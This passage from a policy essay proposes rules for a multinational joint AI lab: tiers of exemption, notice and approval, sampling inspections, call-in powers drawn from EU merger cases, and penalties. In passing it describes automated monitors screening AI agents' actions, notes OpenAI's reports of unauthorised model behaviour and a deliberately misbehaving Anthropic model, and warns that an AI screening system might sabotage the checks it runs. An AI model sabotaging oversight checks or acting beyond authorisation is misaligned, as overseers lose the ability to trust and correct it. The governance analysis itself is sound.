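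If a study leaves a model's parameters unchanged, staff can end the job and delete the copy, and the lab has gained only information. Changing the parameters creates a new model that the council has never assessed. The rule should still exempt training a sparse autoencoder, because this changes the autoencoder's parameters but not those of the model under study. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its stored weights, by altering its internal activity while it runs. The rule should count this as a change to the model if it makes the model more willing or able to do harm.

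The results need a rule because both governments and developers have reasons to withhold them. Outside reviewers in 2026 worked under terms that gave the company a large say over what they published:

- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred. They said that, apart from removals they described, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.
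- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the aim was to protect information that could help other developers.

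Anthropic's reason is partly valid, because rivals can learn from test results how to make progress. It would apply less to members of a joint lab, who already own the work, though a member might still fear that another would pass the results to its own companies. The first explanation of an incident can be wrong. Anthropic initially described its three cases as closer to operational failures but, after more analysis, concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. If only the project team had held the records, nobody else could have corrected the mistake. A joint lab could store its records where representatives of several members can read them and no member can delete them alone.

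A member may also want to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that has seen them can train for them. Google DeepMind (2026) has announced a pilot with partners including Singapore's AI safety institute that uses cryptography to keep outside tests confidential while they run on one of the company's smaller models. With a system like this, a government could hide the questions from the lab and share the scores with the other members.

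A clause for a joint lab might read as follows:

An evaluation or interpretability project may start without consent or individual notice if it meets four conditions. It must use a listed version of a model, and the model must run in a closed environment that someone outside the project has recently checked. Nobody may change the model's parameters or otherwise make it more dangerous. The lab must keep the full results where several members can read them.

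Under this clause, the search for the adding circuit would be exempt, and so would a project like Gemma Scope despite its size. OpenAI's hacking tests would not qualify, because of the model and the connection. Anthropic's deliberately misbehaving model and the automated alignment researchers would not qualify either, because both projects involved changing a model's parameters.

A project that fails the conditions for exemption should not automatically go to a council vote, or a member could again block a test whose results it feared. The lab's own safety staff could decide instead. They could delay the work until the team has repaired the environment or arranged supervision, but could not refuse it because of what it might reveal. The main burden would fall on interpretability researchers, who often want to study the newest model before the council has listed any version of it. The lab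 could reduce that burden by also listing a setup for new models in which the model processes only fixed text and has no tools, and the weights stay under the lab's strictest security.

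## What must a notice contain, and what can governments do with it?

A notice lets governments act on a project that did not need their approval, but how much they can do depends mainly on when they receive it. The three-day fine-tuning job would need a notice under any rule based on what the lab's models can do. The team could file it some days before the job or when it starts, or management could include the job in a later report on all such work.

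### Before, at or after the start

With advance notice and a waiting period, governments can stop a lab from creating a dangerous model. They can also prevent accidents during the work, for example by sending someone to check that a test environment is cut off from the internet. But they have no results to judge yet, and a two-day wait would turn a three-day job into a five-day one. The treaty must also specify whether the lab may go ahead if nobody answers, as in American merger review, or must wait for a reply, as under the 25-day notice for chip exports.

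If the team files at the start, the job is already running when anyone reads the notice. If it files at six on a Friday evening and a reader opens the notice at nine on Monday morning, a 72-hour job has run for 63 hours. The reader can still cancel the rest, lock the weights and stop the team from repeating the work. That is almost as good as advance notice if the danger is that someone will copy or misuse the finished model, but it is too late if the danger lies in the run itself. Most of Anthropic's test runs that reached outside systems, for example, would probably have finished over the weekend. American biosafety rules let some gene research start on the day it is registered, but only if the work suits the lowest level of containment.

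To delay researchers as little as possible, a joint lab could put the waiting period after a job rather than before it. The fine-tuning job would start as soon as the team filed its notice, but the new weights would stay locked in the project's storage for two working days after the job ended. The team could study the model during that time but not copy it or connect it to anything. Hacking tests would still need a check beforehand, since they could cause harm within the first hour.

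Periodic reports cannot stop any of the jobs they cover. Governments can use them to tighten the rules for the next period, cut a budget or order an audit, and to see trends that no single notice would reveal. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. But such reports go out of date quickly. In the same report, daily spending on coding agents at the 90th percentile of researchers rose 105 percent between September and October, so a quarterly report that ended in September would have given less than half the next month's figure. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would have the same weakness.

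### Five entries

The table shows a notice for the fine-tuning job, with the changes that would require a new one.

| Entry | What the team writes | Change that requires a new notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train the model to find faults in the lab's own software | Use on anyone else's software |
| Model | Last year's model, exact version, filters on, date of the council's last assessment | Another version, or filters off |
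| Computing | 16 H100s for 72 hours, which is 1,152 chip-hours or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP; no related runs in the past year | More than 1,400 chip-hours in total |
| Safeguards | No internet connection; another team checked the environment last week; weights stay in project storage | Any outside connection, or any copy of the weights |
| Responsible person | The project leader and a deputy, either of whom can stop the job | A new leader or deputy |

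Readers can check most of these entries against the lab's records. Job logs show the model version and the chip-hours, and a network test shows whether the environment is closed. A team's stated purpose is harder to check, but the training data can contradict it. If a team says it is looking for faults in the lab's own software but trains on descriptions of banking systems, someone should ask why. Having the purpose in writing also gives management grounds to withdraw exemptions from a team that misdescribed its work.

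The notice's entry for a responsible person matters more as agents take over routine research. OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 35 percent of tasks involving launching training runs and 79 percent of those involving monitoring them. An agent might therefore start and monitor a run, but the council needs a person who can answer questions and has the authority to stop it.

Drafters will want to add entries, because any detail might help in some future case. American merger filings show the burden this can create. The FTC revised its filing form, and a federal district court invalidated the revision. According to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026), the FTC has obtained a pause in its appeal until the end of 2026, while the agencies consider whether to rewrite the form. They have asked the public how to reduce the burden on harmless deals and still spot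 harmful ones. Every company has to fill in the whole form, although officials need the extra detail for only a few deals. A joint lab could keep the notice to five entries and let readers ask for more about the projects that worry them.

### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If each agent started one experiment a day and a reader spent five minutes on each notice, the lab would need more than 300 full-time readers, and about 2.7 million notices would arrive between quarterly council meetings. Many agents write ordinary software or share an experiment, so the real number of notices would be lower. If only one agent in a hundred started an experiment each day, reading the 300 notices would still fill three people's working day, with no time left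 for follow-up.

Merger authorities work on a much smaller scale. American agencies received about six or seven reports per working day in 2020, and the European Commission received fewer than two per working day in 2025.

Anthropic relies on automated systems, rather than people, to check its agents' work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. Another system examines transcripts, the written records of what agents did, and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People read about 50 of these. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million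 a week. People therefore read roughly one in every one to two million. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether those 50 were the right ones to read.

Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for people, and that the median Anthropic employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. A rule that made agents wait for a reader before each experiment would add to these delays.

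### Programmes, summaries and samples

Management could instead file one notice for a whole research programme, listing the models it may use, its subjects, its safeguards and a ceiling on chip-hours. Jobs within those limits could start without another notice, and the software that assigns jobs to chips could block any other job until someone filed a separate one. A lab that filed twice a year for each of 150 programmes would produce 300 notices a year, fewer than the European Commission handles. A vague notice, such as one for a programme to "improve reasoning", could cover almost anything. The council could therefore require each notice to name its models and ceiling, and to lapse after six months.

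Governments would also need a regular summary of exempt work, with details such as the number of jobs, the chip-hours spent on each model, the number of jobs just under a threshold, and the actions that monitors blocked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a lab divides its computing power.

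Such figures depend on definitions. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its computing for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* explains that the company counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A lab that counted it as safety work would report a higher share for the same research. The council should therefore write the definitions itself. It would also want descriptions of individual failures, because an average can hide a single job that went wrong. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and started with six.

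Inspectors can test whether the summaries are true by examining a random sample of exempt jobs. If a share *p* of those jobs break the rules and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the lab runs 100,000 exempt jobs in a quarter and inspectors examine 300. If 1 percent of the jobs break the rules, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. The chance falls to 26 percent if one job in a thousand breaks the rules, and to 0.3 percent if only a single job does. Sampling can therefore reveal that a lab routinely misdescribes its work, but it will usually miss an isolated secret project.

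Inspectors can improve their chances by taking more of the sample from jobs just below a limit and from those on the most capable models. They should also sample work that automated monitors did not flag, to learn what the monitors miss. Management should not choose the sample. Each government could submit a secret number, and the lab could combine them to pick the jobs, so no member could predict the choice unless all the others colluded. For each job chosen, inspectors could compare the log with the code, rerun part of the work and interview the researchers. Scher and Thiergart considered interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and pointed to strong precedent for them.

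### Calling in a case below the threshold

Even good thresholds will exempt some projects that governments later want to examine. Merger authorities have the same problem, and some have call-in powers. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, quoted in ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024), lets one or more member states ask the European Commission to examine a merger that lacks a "Community dimension", meaning it falls below the EU's own thresholds. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging such requests even from countries whose own law gave them no power to review the deal.

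The main test was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina is an American genetic analysis company, and Grail develops blood tests to detect cancer early. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), Grail had no sales anywhere in the world, so the deal met neither the EU threshold nor any national one. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal. France did so, and Greece, Belgium, Norway, Iceland and the Netherlands joined the request. A lower EU court upheld the Commission's approach in 2022, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2024 and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the requests.

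The Court of Justice held that countries could not refer a merger that their own law gave them no power to examine. Companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review, by which authority and under what procedure. The law firm GA_P (2024) summarised the reasoning as a balance between controlling harmful mergers and giving companies a predictable system with a clear division of powers. The lower court had seen the regulation as a "corrective mechanism" that could reach any merger with significant effects on competition.

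Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* (2024) called the ruling a somewhat pyrrhic victory, because Illumina had already divested Grail in June 2024 on the Commission's order. The Commission used the new approach sparingly, and Better Regulation lists three other deals that it took up. Still, any company buying a small, promising rival had to allow for the chance that the Commission would take up its deal too.

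The Commission had a good reason to want the power, because a company with no sales can matter a great deal to future competition and a sales threshold will always miss it. A FLOP threshold can miss the fine-tuning job in much the same way.

Several EU countries have since given their own authorities call-in powers, which the ruling did not forbid. Italy used one to ask the Commission to examine Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up. The Commission approved the deal in December 2024, but Nvidia still sued. CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai bid* reports that Nvidia objected to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", arguing that they breached legal certainty. A ruling for Nvidia could limit this kind of referral too.

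In June 2026 the Commission and the national authorities published principles for using these powers. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission And ECN Adopt Joint Statement On Key Principles For Merger Call-in Mechanisms* (2026), an authority should call in only deals that appear capable of causing material harm in its territory, and in principle only within a set period. It should also offer guidance, consultations and voluntary notification, so that companies can find out early whether a deal might be called in. Mondaq thought businesses might still need more clarity.

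A joint lab's treaty could follow these principles. A member would have 30 days after a project appeared in a notice or summary to call it in, and would state in writing what harm it expected. The project would then stop for five working days and resume unless the council voted to extend the pause. After the 30 days, only new evidence would justify a call-in. A team unsure how the rules applied to its project could ask for an answer before starting.

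The lab's researchers need less certainty than merging companies do. If a government halted the three-day job, the lab would lose at most 1,152 chip-hours, whereas Illumina had to give up a whole business. Governments could therefore accept a wide call-in power over short jobs and a narrower one over programmes that have run for years. But the treaty should state the power explicitly. The Commission lost because it had read an existing article too broadly, and a council that inferred a call-in power from a general clause about oversight could provoke the same dispute after its first scare.

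### Who may read a notice

A notice may reveal what the lab is trying to do, and a year of notices would give readers an overview of its research. Nine governments would receive them under Forethought's plan. If ten officials in each could read them, 90 people outside the lab would know which methods looked promising, and some of those governments would have their own AI companies to help. The entry on safeguards is sensitive too, since a thief could use it to find where the protection is weakest.

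Restricting notices to a few readers also keeps others from verifying the claims in them, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR had found no clear bottleneck that would stop AI development at Anthropic from speeding up further. Readers had to take that finding on trust because the company had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

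A small secretariat with security clearance could reduce both problems. Its staff, drawn from several members, would read every notice in full. Governments would receive a short version with the type of work, the model, the chip-hours and the name of the person responsible, and could ask to read the full notice in a secure room. Scher and colleagues proposed something similar in their draft treaty, which would let the Executive Council invite selected other countries to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed. They also listed leaks through verification among the drawbacks of their plan.

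The other governments would have to trust the secretariat, but one of its staff might secretly report to their own government, or the office might grow too close to management. To reduce these risks, at least two people of different nationalities could read each notice, and any member could have a random selection opened in full. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which should show whether such insiders stay independent. Computers could also do some of the reading. Scher and Thiergart described protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined state.

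### How a notification tier goes wrong

Notification can turn into approval without any change in the rules. A delegate might call the director and say that her government would be more comfortable if a project waited until the next meeting. The director depends on that government for money, so the project waits, and no vote or record shows why. Officials can also delay a project by asking questions, as American merger agencies do formally when they request more information and so extend the waiting period. Regulators sometimes replace notification with approval openly, as NIH proposes to do for research that can now start as soon as it is registered.

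The treaty could require members to put every objection in writing and send it to all other members. An objection would lapse after two days unless the objecting member used its call-in power. Readers would get only one round of questions. The director would report each quarter how many projects had started late after a notice, and why.

The notification tier can also become paperwork that nobody reads. South Korea's false report about its irradiated fuel went uncorrected for two decades, even after the IAEA found traces of plutonium. A notice is of little use unless someone compares it with other evidence and follows up any mismatch. A joint lab could test the people who read its notices by adding a few invented ones with obvious warning signs each month and counting how many they catch.

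The American merger exemption of 2001 is a reason for the council to be careful about dropping a category of notice because it has raised no questions for a year. Merger notices had worked mainly by deterrence, which does not show up in the files. It would be safer to drop the notice for half the teams first and compare their job logs with those of the other half.

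## How would a three-tier schedule sort a joint lab's projects?

A joint lab would need one schedule that a team can check before it starts to see which tier its project is in. To write the schedule, the governing council has to decide when the benefits of approval outweigh its drawbacks.

### When approval is worth its cost

For a given kind of work, approval is better than notice if

*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*

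Here *p* is the chance that one project causes harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *d* is the extra share of that harm that approval would prevent, and *c* is the extra burden of approval per project. *H* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as working days.

In this invented example, a harmful project does damage equal to 100,000 working days, approval prevents half of that, and each approval takes 10 working days of paperwork and delay. If one project in 10,000 causes harm, approval saves an average of 5 days per project, less than the 10 it takes, so notice is better. If one in 1,000 causes harm, approval saves an average of 50 days per project and is worth requiring. The break-even point is one in 5,000.

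The same comparison applies to the choice between notice and exemption. If a notice takes a tenth of a working day and prevents a fifth of the harm, it is worth requiring once more than one project in 200,000 is harmful. If delegating review to two colleagues reduced the time lost to one day per project and still prevented half the harm, the threshold for requiring approval would fall from one harmful project in 5,000 to one in 50,000.

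Nobody knows *p* for new kinds of work. A lab that had never seen a harmful project would need about 15,000 harmless ones to be 95 percent sure that the rate was below one in 5,000. Without such a record, the result depends on guesses. Suppose the council sees a 90 percent chance that the rate is one in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, which favours approval. If the council lowers the chance of the higher rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average falls to about one in 9,000, which favours notice.

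The comparison is also a poor guide to irreversible harm. If a fine-tuning job damages a shared database, staff can restore the data and move such jobs to a stricter tier, but a stricter tier cannot reverse the harm once someone has copied the weights of the lab's strongest model. The damage from copied weights is also hard to estimate. If it were 1,000 times larger than in the example, the break-even point would be one in 5 million, a rate too low for any record to confirm. The council could reasonably use the comparison for harm it can repair, and require consent for a short list of actions it cannot undo.

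The value of *d* depends on the reviewer. In the 2026 testing incidents, it would have been close to zero for a council vote but much higher for an engineer who inspected the connection.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is for a lab with 100,000 H100s, and its numbers are guesses. Management would apply the rules in order and stop at the first that fits.

1. The council must approve training that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting related runs, and any copying of the strongest model's weights to an outside site.
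2. The lab's safety staff must approve any training that starts from the strongest model, and any test in which a model with reduced safeguards can reach outside systems. Two of them, from different member countries and outside the project, decide within one working day.
3. Evaluations and interpretability projects are exempt if they use a listed model in a closed environment, leave it unchanged and keep full records. Other training is exempt up to 1,400 chip-hours, counting related runs, unless it starts from a model that the council has listed as dangerous.
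4. Everything else may start once the team files a notice.

The second rule belongs in the approval tier because the council would name the safety staff as the body that consents. The table applies the schedule to eight projects.

| Project | Details | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | Most of the lab's chips for four months, close to 10²⁷ FLOP | Council approval |
| Mid-sized test run | New model, 1,000 chips for 12 days, about 10²⁴ FLOP | Notice |
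| Fine-tune of the strongest model | 16 chips for three days, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Safety staff approval |
| Isolated evaluation | Listed model, closed environment, 200 chip-hours | Exempt |
| Networked evaluation | Hacking test with filters off and a live connection | Safety staff approval |
| Interpretability study | Search for the adding circuit in an old, small model | Exempt |
| New training algorithm | Optimiser test on a small model, 10²⁰ FLOP | Exempt |
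| Batch of automated experiments | AI agents run 2,000 experiments of 10 chip-hours each | One notice |

The frontier run and the adding circuit are easy to sort. The mid-sized run is harder, because it may be a rehearsal for the frontier run. The lab could do dozens of such runs with only a notification before the council voted on the frontier run, and by then delegates would find it hard to refuse. The notice should therefore name any larger run that the mid-sized run prepares for.

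The fine-tuning rule has the opposite fault, since even a ten-minute adjustment to the strongest model's tone would need two signatures. Safety staff could give one approval for a series of similar jobs. The isolated evaluation is exempt only while it stays isolated. If the person who checked the environment missed an open connection, the team would be running a networked evaluation without knowing it.

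Comparing the working days lost and saved works poorly for the batch of 2,000 experiments, because the result depends on whether they are assessed singly or together. If each experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, approving it separately would take 10 working days and save an expected 5, so notice would be the better choice. One approval for the whole batch would also take 10 days but save an expected 10,000, which would put the batch in the approval tier. Reviewers would probably prevent much less than half the harm, though, because the agents choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last. Reviewers could still approve limits on the agents' work, such as which models the agents may change.

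### The small algorithm test

Under the schedule, the two researchers with the new optimiser need neither consent nor a notice. This is the schedule's most doubtful result. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pre-training, the first large training run, that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used for the experiments in each one's original paper. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more computing than GPT-2's training took, or more than eight H100s at once. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in under an hour. The schedule would exempt more than a hundred times as much.

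Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, left out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested the ideas in larger models, so each discovery took more computing than he counted. He also found that the computing used in such papers was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical experiment that uses substantial computing would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 and need a notice under the schedule. But he expected researchers under a cap to economise, so an exempt limit might encourage discoveries that fit beneath it.

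There is evidence that small experiments reveal less than this suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before it. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the larger runs of 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times. Most of the other changes they tested each saved less than half the computing at any scale. They concluded that most of the progress they could account for up to 2023 came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, both of which help more at larger scale. Their models were small, with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

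Both findings can be right, since researchers may discover an idea with little compute and learn its full value only by scaling it up. The lab could therefore require teams to name any new method when they give notice of a larger run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considered a similar review especially valuable under an international halt, because people who had developed a method in secret would want to use it on large, monitored clusters. He noted that the review could not catch anyone who trained the final model in a secret data centre. A joint lab would have the same problem if a visiting researcher took an idea home to scale up.

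A duty to report surprising results would help with that, if the rule defined "surprising". It could require teams to tell the safety staff about any method that matched the lab's standard one with half the computing. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer would have triggered a report, but most of the changes they tested would not have. The better balance between model size and data would probably have gone unreported, because it made little difference in small runs.

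Requiring approval before the test would not solve the problem because, as Scher acknowledged, the effects of research are hard to predict. Approval is worthless when *d* is close to zero, even if a discovery could do enormous harm.

### How two camps would redraw it

Neither side in this debate has published a schedule for a joint lab, but each has published rules that suggest one. Scher and colleagues want a halt, and they mention the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" as one possible condition for lifting it. If such a project followed their treaty's principles, any work, however small, that made general-purpose AI more capable would probably need consent.

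The Centre for Future Generations proposes that governments concentrate on strategy. A board of national representatives would approve significant decisions about scaling up and releasing models, and would receive quarterly reports on the rest. The institution's leaders would run daily operations and place each research programme in a higher or lower security tier. Forethought's plan divides responsibilities in a similar way, with members voting by supermajority on a scaling policy and a contractor doing the development.

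| Project | Consent for all capability work | Governments set policy and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | Council approval, if allowed at all | Board approval |
| Mid-sized test run | Approval | Quarterly report |
| Fine-tune of the strongest model | Approval | Management decides, with tighter security |
| Isolated evaluation | Exempt | Quarterly report |
| Networked evaluation | Approval | Management decides, under a safety framework |
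| Interpretability study | Exempt, unless it aims at better training methods | Quarterly report |
| New training algorithm | Approval, even at small scale | Management decides |
| Batch of automated experiments | Approval, with automated checks of the code | Management decides, within a computing budget |

The second column is stricter than it looks. Before a new programme began, its director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it to a panel of independent experts, which would then advise the institution's leaders on whether to approve it. The director would have wide freedom only after this review, for five to seven years. The Centre for Future Generations worried that public bodies often audit small sub-projects closely while nobody can explain why the larger programme started. It also warned that countries with much influence over funding might favour projects that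 helped their own industries.

The two camps disagree about several facts, including the speed of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A yearly review of the thresholds might be enough at the slowest rate, but at the fastest, the computing needed would fall a hundredfold in little more than a year, and work that was safe to exempt in January could be dangerous by December.

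They also differ on how much a lab loses through delay. Scher and colleagues assume a worldwide halt, under which a lab loses little by waiting for consent. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint lab with rivals outside the treaty would be closer to the second case. So how much a lab loses by waiting for approval depends partly on whether other countries have stopped too.

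Automation might narrow this disagreement. Scher suggested that AI systems could screen research plans and code, and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Approval would then take much less time than the 10 days in the example. But he pointed out that users might trick the screening system, that the system might sabotage the checks, and that outsiders would struggle to confirm it had reviewed everything. A joint lab could test whether such systems work well enough on its own projects.

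The largest disagreement is about the harm. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and stakes that high favour requiring approval for almost any work that contributes to the danger. The Centre for Future Generations expects the risks to grow as models improve, and would add checks when a model passes a threshold agreed in advance. This works only if tests detect in time that a model has reached the threshold.

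### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Some projects will not fit clearly into one tier. Under the MIRI draft, a division with a representative from every country would interpret the boundaries and answer researchers' questions. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the institution's leaders would classify programmes. Both arrangements have a weakness in a joint lab, because a country's representative may want to slow a rival's project and a manager usually wants projects to start.

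A mixed panel would balance these interests. Management could choose one member and the council two, from different countries, and a majority would decide within two working days. While waiting, the team would follow the stricter rule. If the panel missed its deadline, the team could give notice and start with the weights locked, unless the project involved an outside connection or an action reserved for the council. The panel would send each decision to all teams, so that those with similar projects would not need to ask again.

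Moving a whole activity to another tier calls for more authority. The director might have an emergency power, like the one in the MIRI draft, to tighten a rule immediately for thirty days, but would need a vote to renew the change. Loosening a rule should always need a vote, because the evidence for it takes time to collect. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could change the tiers alone. Writing them into the scaling policy would not fully prevent this, because the plan requires a two-thirds majority to agree on the policy but does not mention amendments. The treaty would have to require that majority for both the policy and its amendments.

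The council could also agree on some changes beforehand, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes for its institution's governance. For example, if a test showed that a model trained with just under 1,400 chip-hours could attack software, the exempt limit would automatically fall to a tenth of its value. Members would then not have to argue about the change during an emergency, when some might benefit from delay.

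### Penalties for misclassification

The MIRI draft would require each country to have an agency that punishes restricted research, with penalties proportionate to the violation but severe enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues cited the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which included prison sentences for unauthorised disclosures. A joint lab would mostly deal with lesser offences, such as describing a fine-tuning job as an evaluation.

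Severe penalties alone would not deter them. Inspecting a random 300 of 100,000 exempt jobs would catch a cheating team only 0.3 percent of the time, so the penalty would have to delay the team by more than 3,300 days, or about nine years, to outweigh the gain from skipping a ten-day wait. If inspectors examined half of all jobs just below a limit, a delay of a little over 20 days would be enough. Reports from colleagues would raise the chance of detection further. Scher pointed to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

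Heavy penalties would also discourage people from admitting mistakes. If a team described its project accurately but the panel put it in the wrong tier, the team should only have to follow the corrected rule. A team that promptly reported its own mistake could be treated the same way, while a careless one might lose its exemptions for six months. Scher noted that registering plans in advance makes these cases easier to tell apart, because someone who avoided registration can hardly claim to have misunderstood the category.

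Deliberate deception deserves a heavier penalty. The Centre for Future Generations would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. Management could also remove the people responsible from sensitive work and bar them from using the strongest models. For member governments, the Centre proposes penalties from a temporary loss of voting rights to expulsion. A joint lab would need similar penalties, because otherwise a government could encourage its nationals to disguise a project, let them take the punishment and ask someone else to continue the work.
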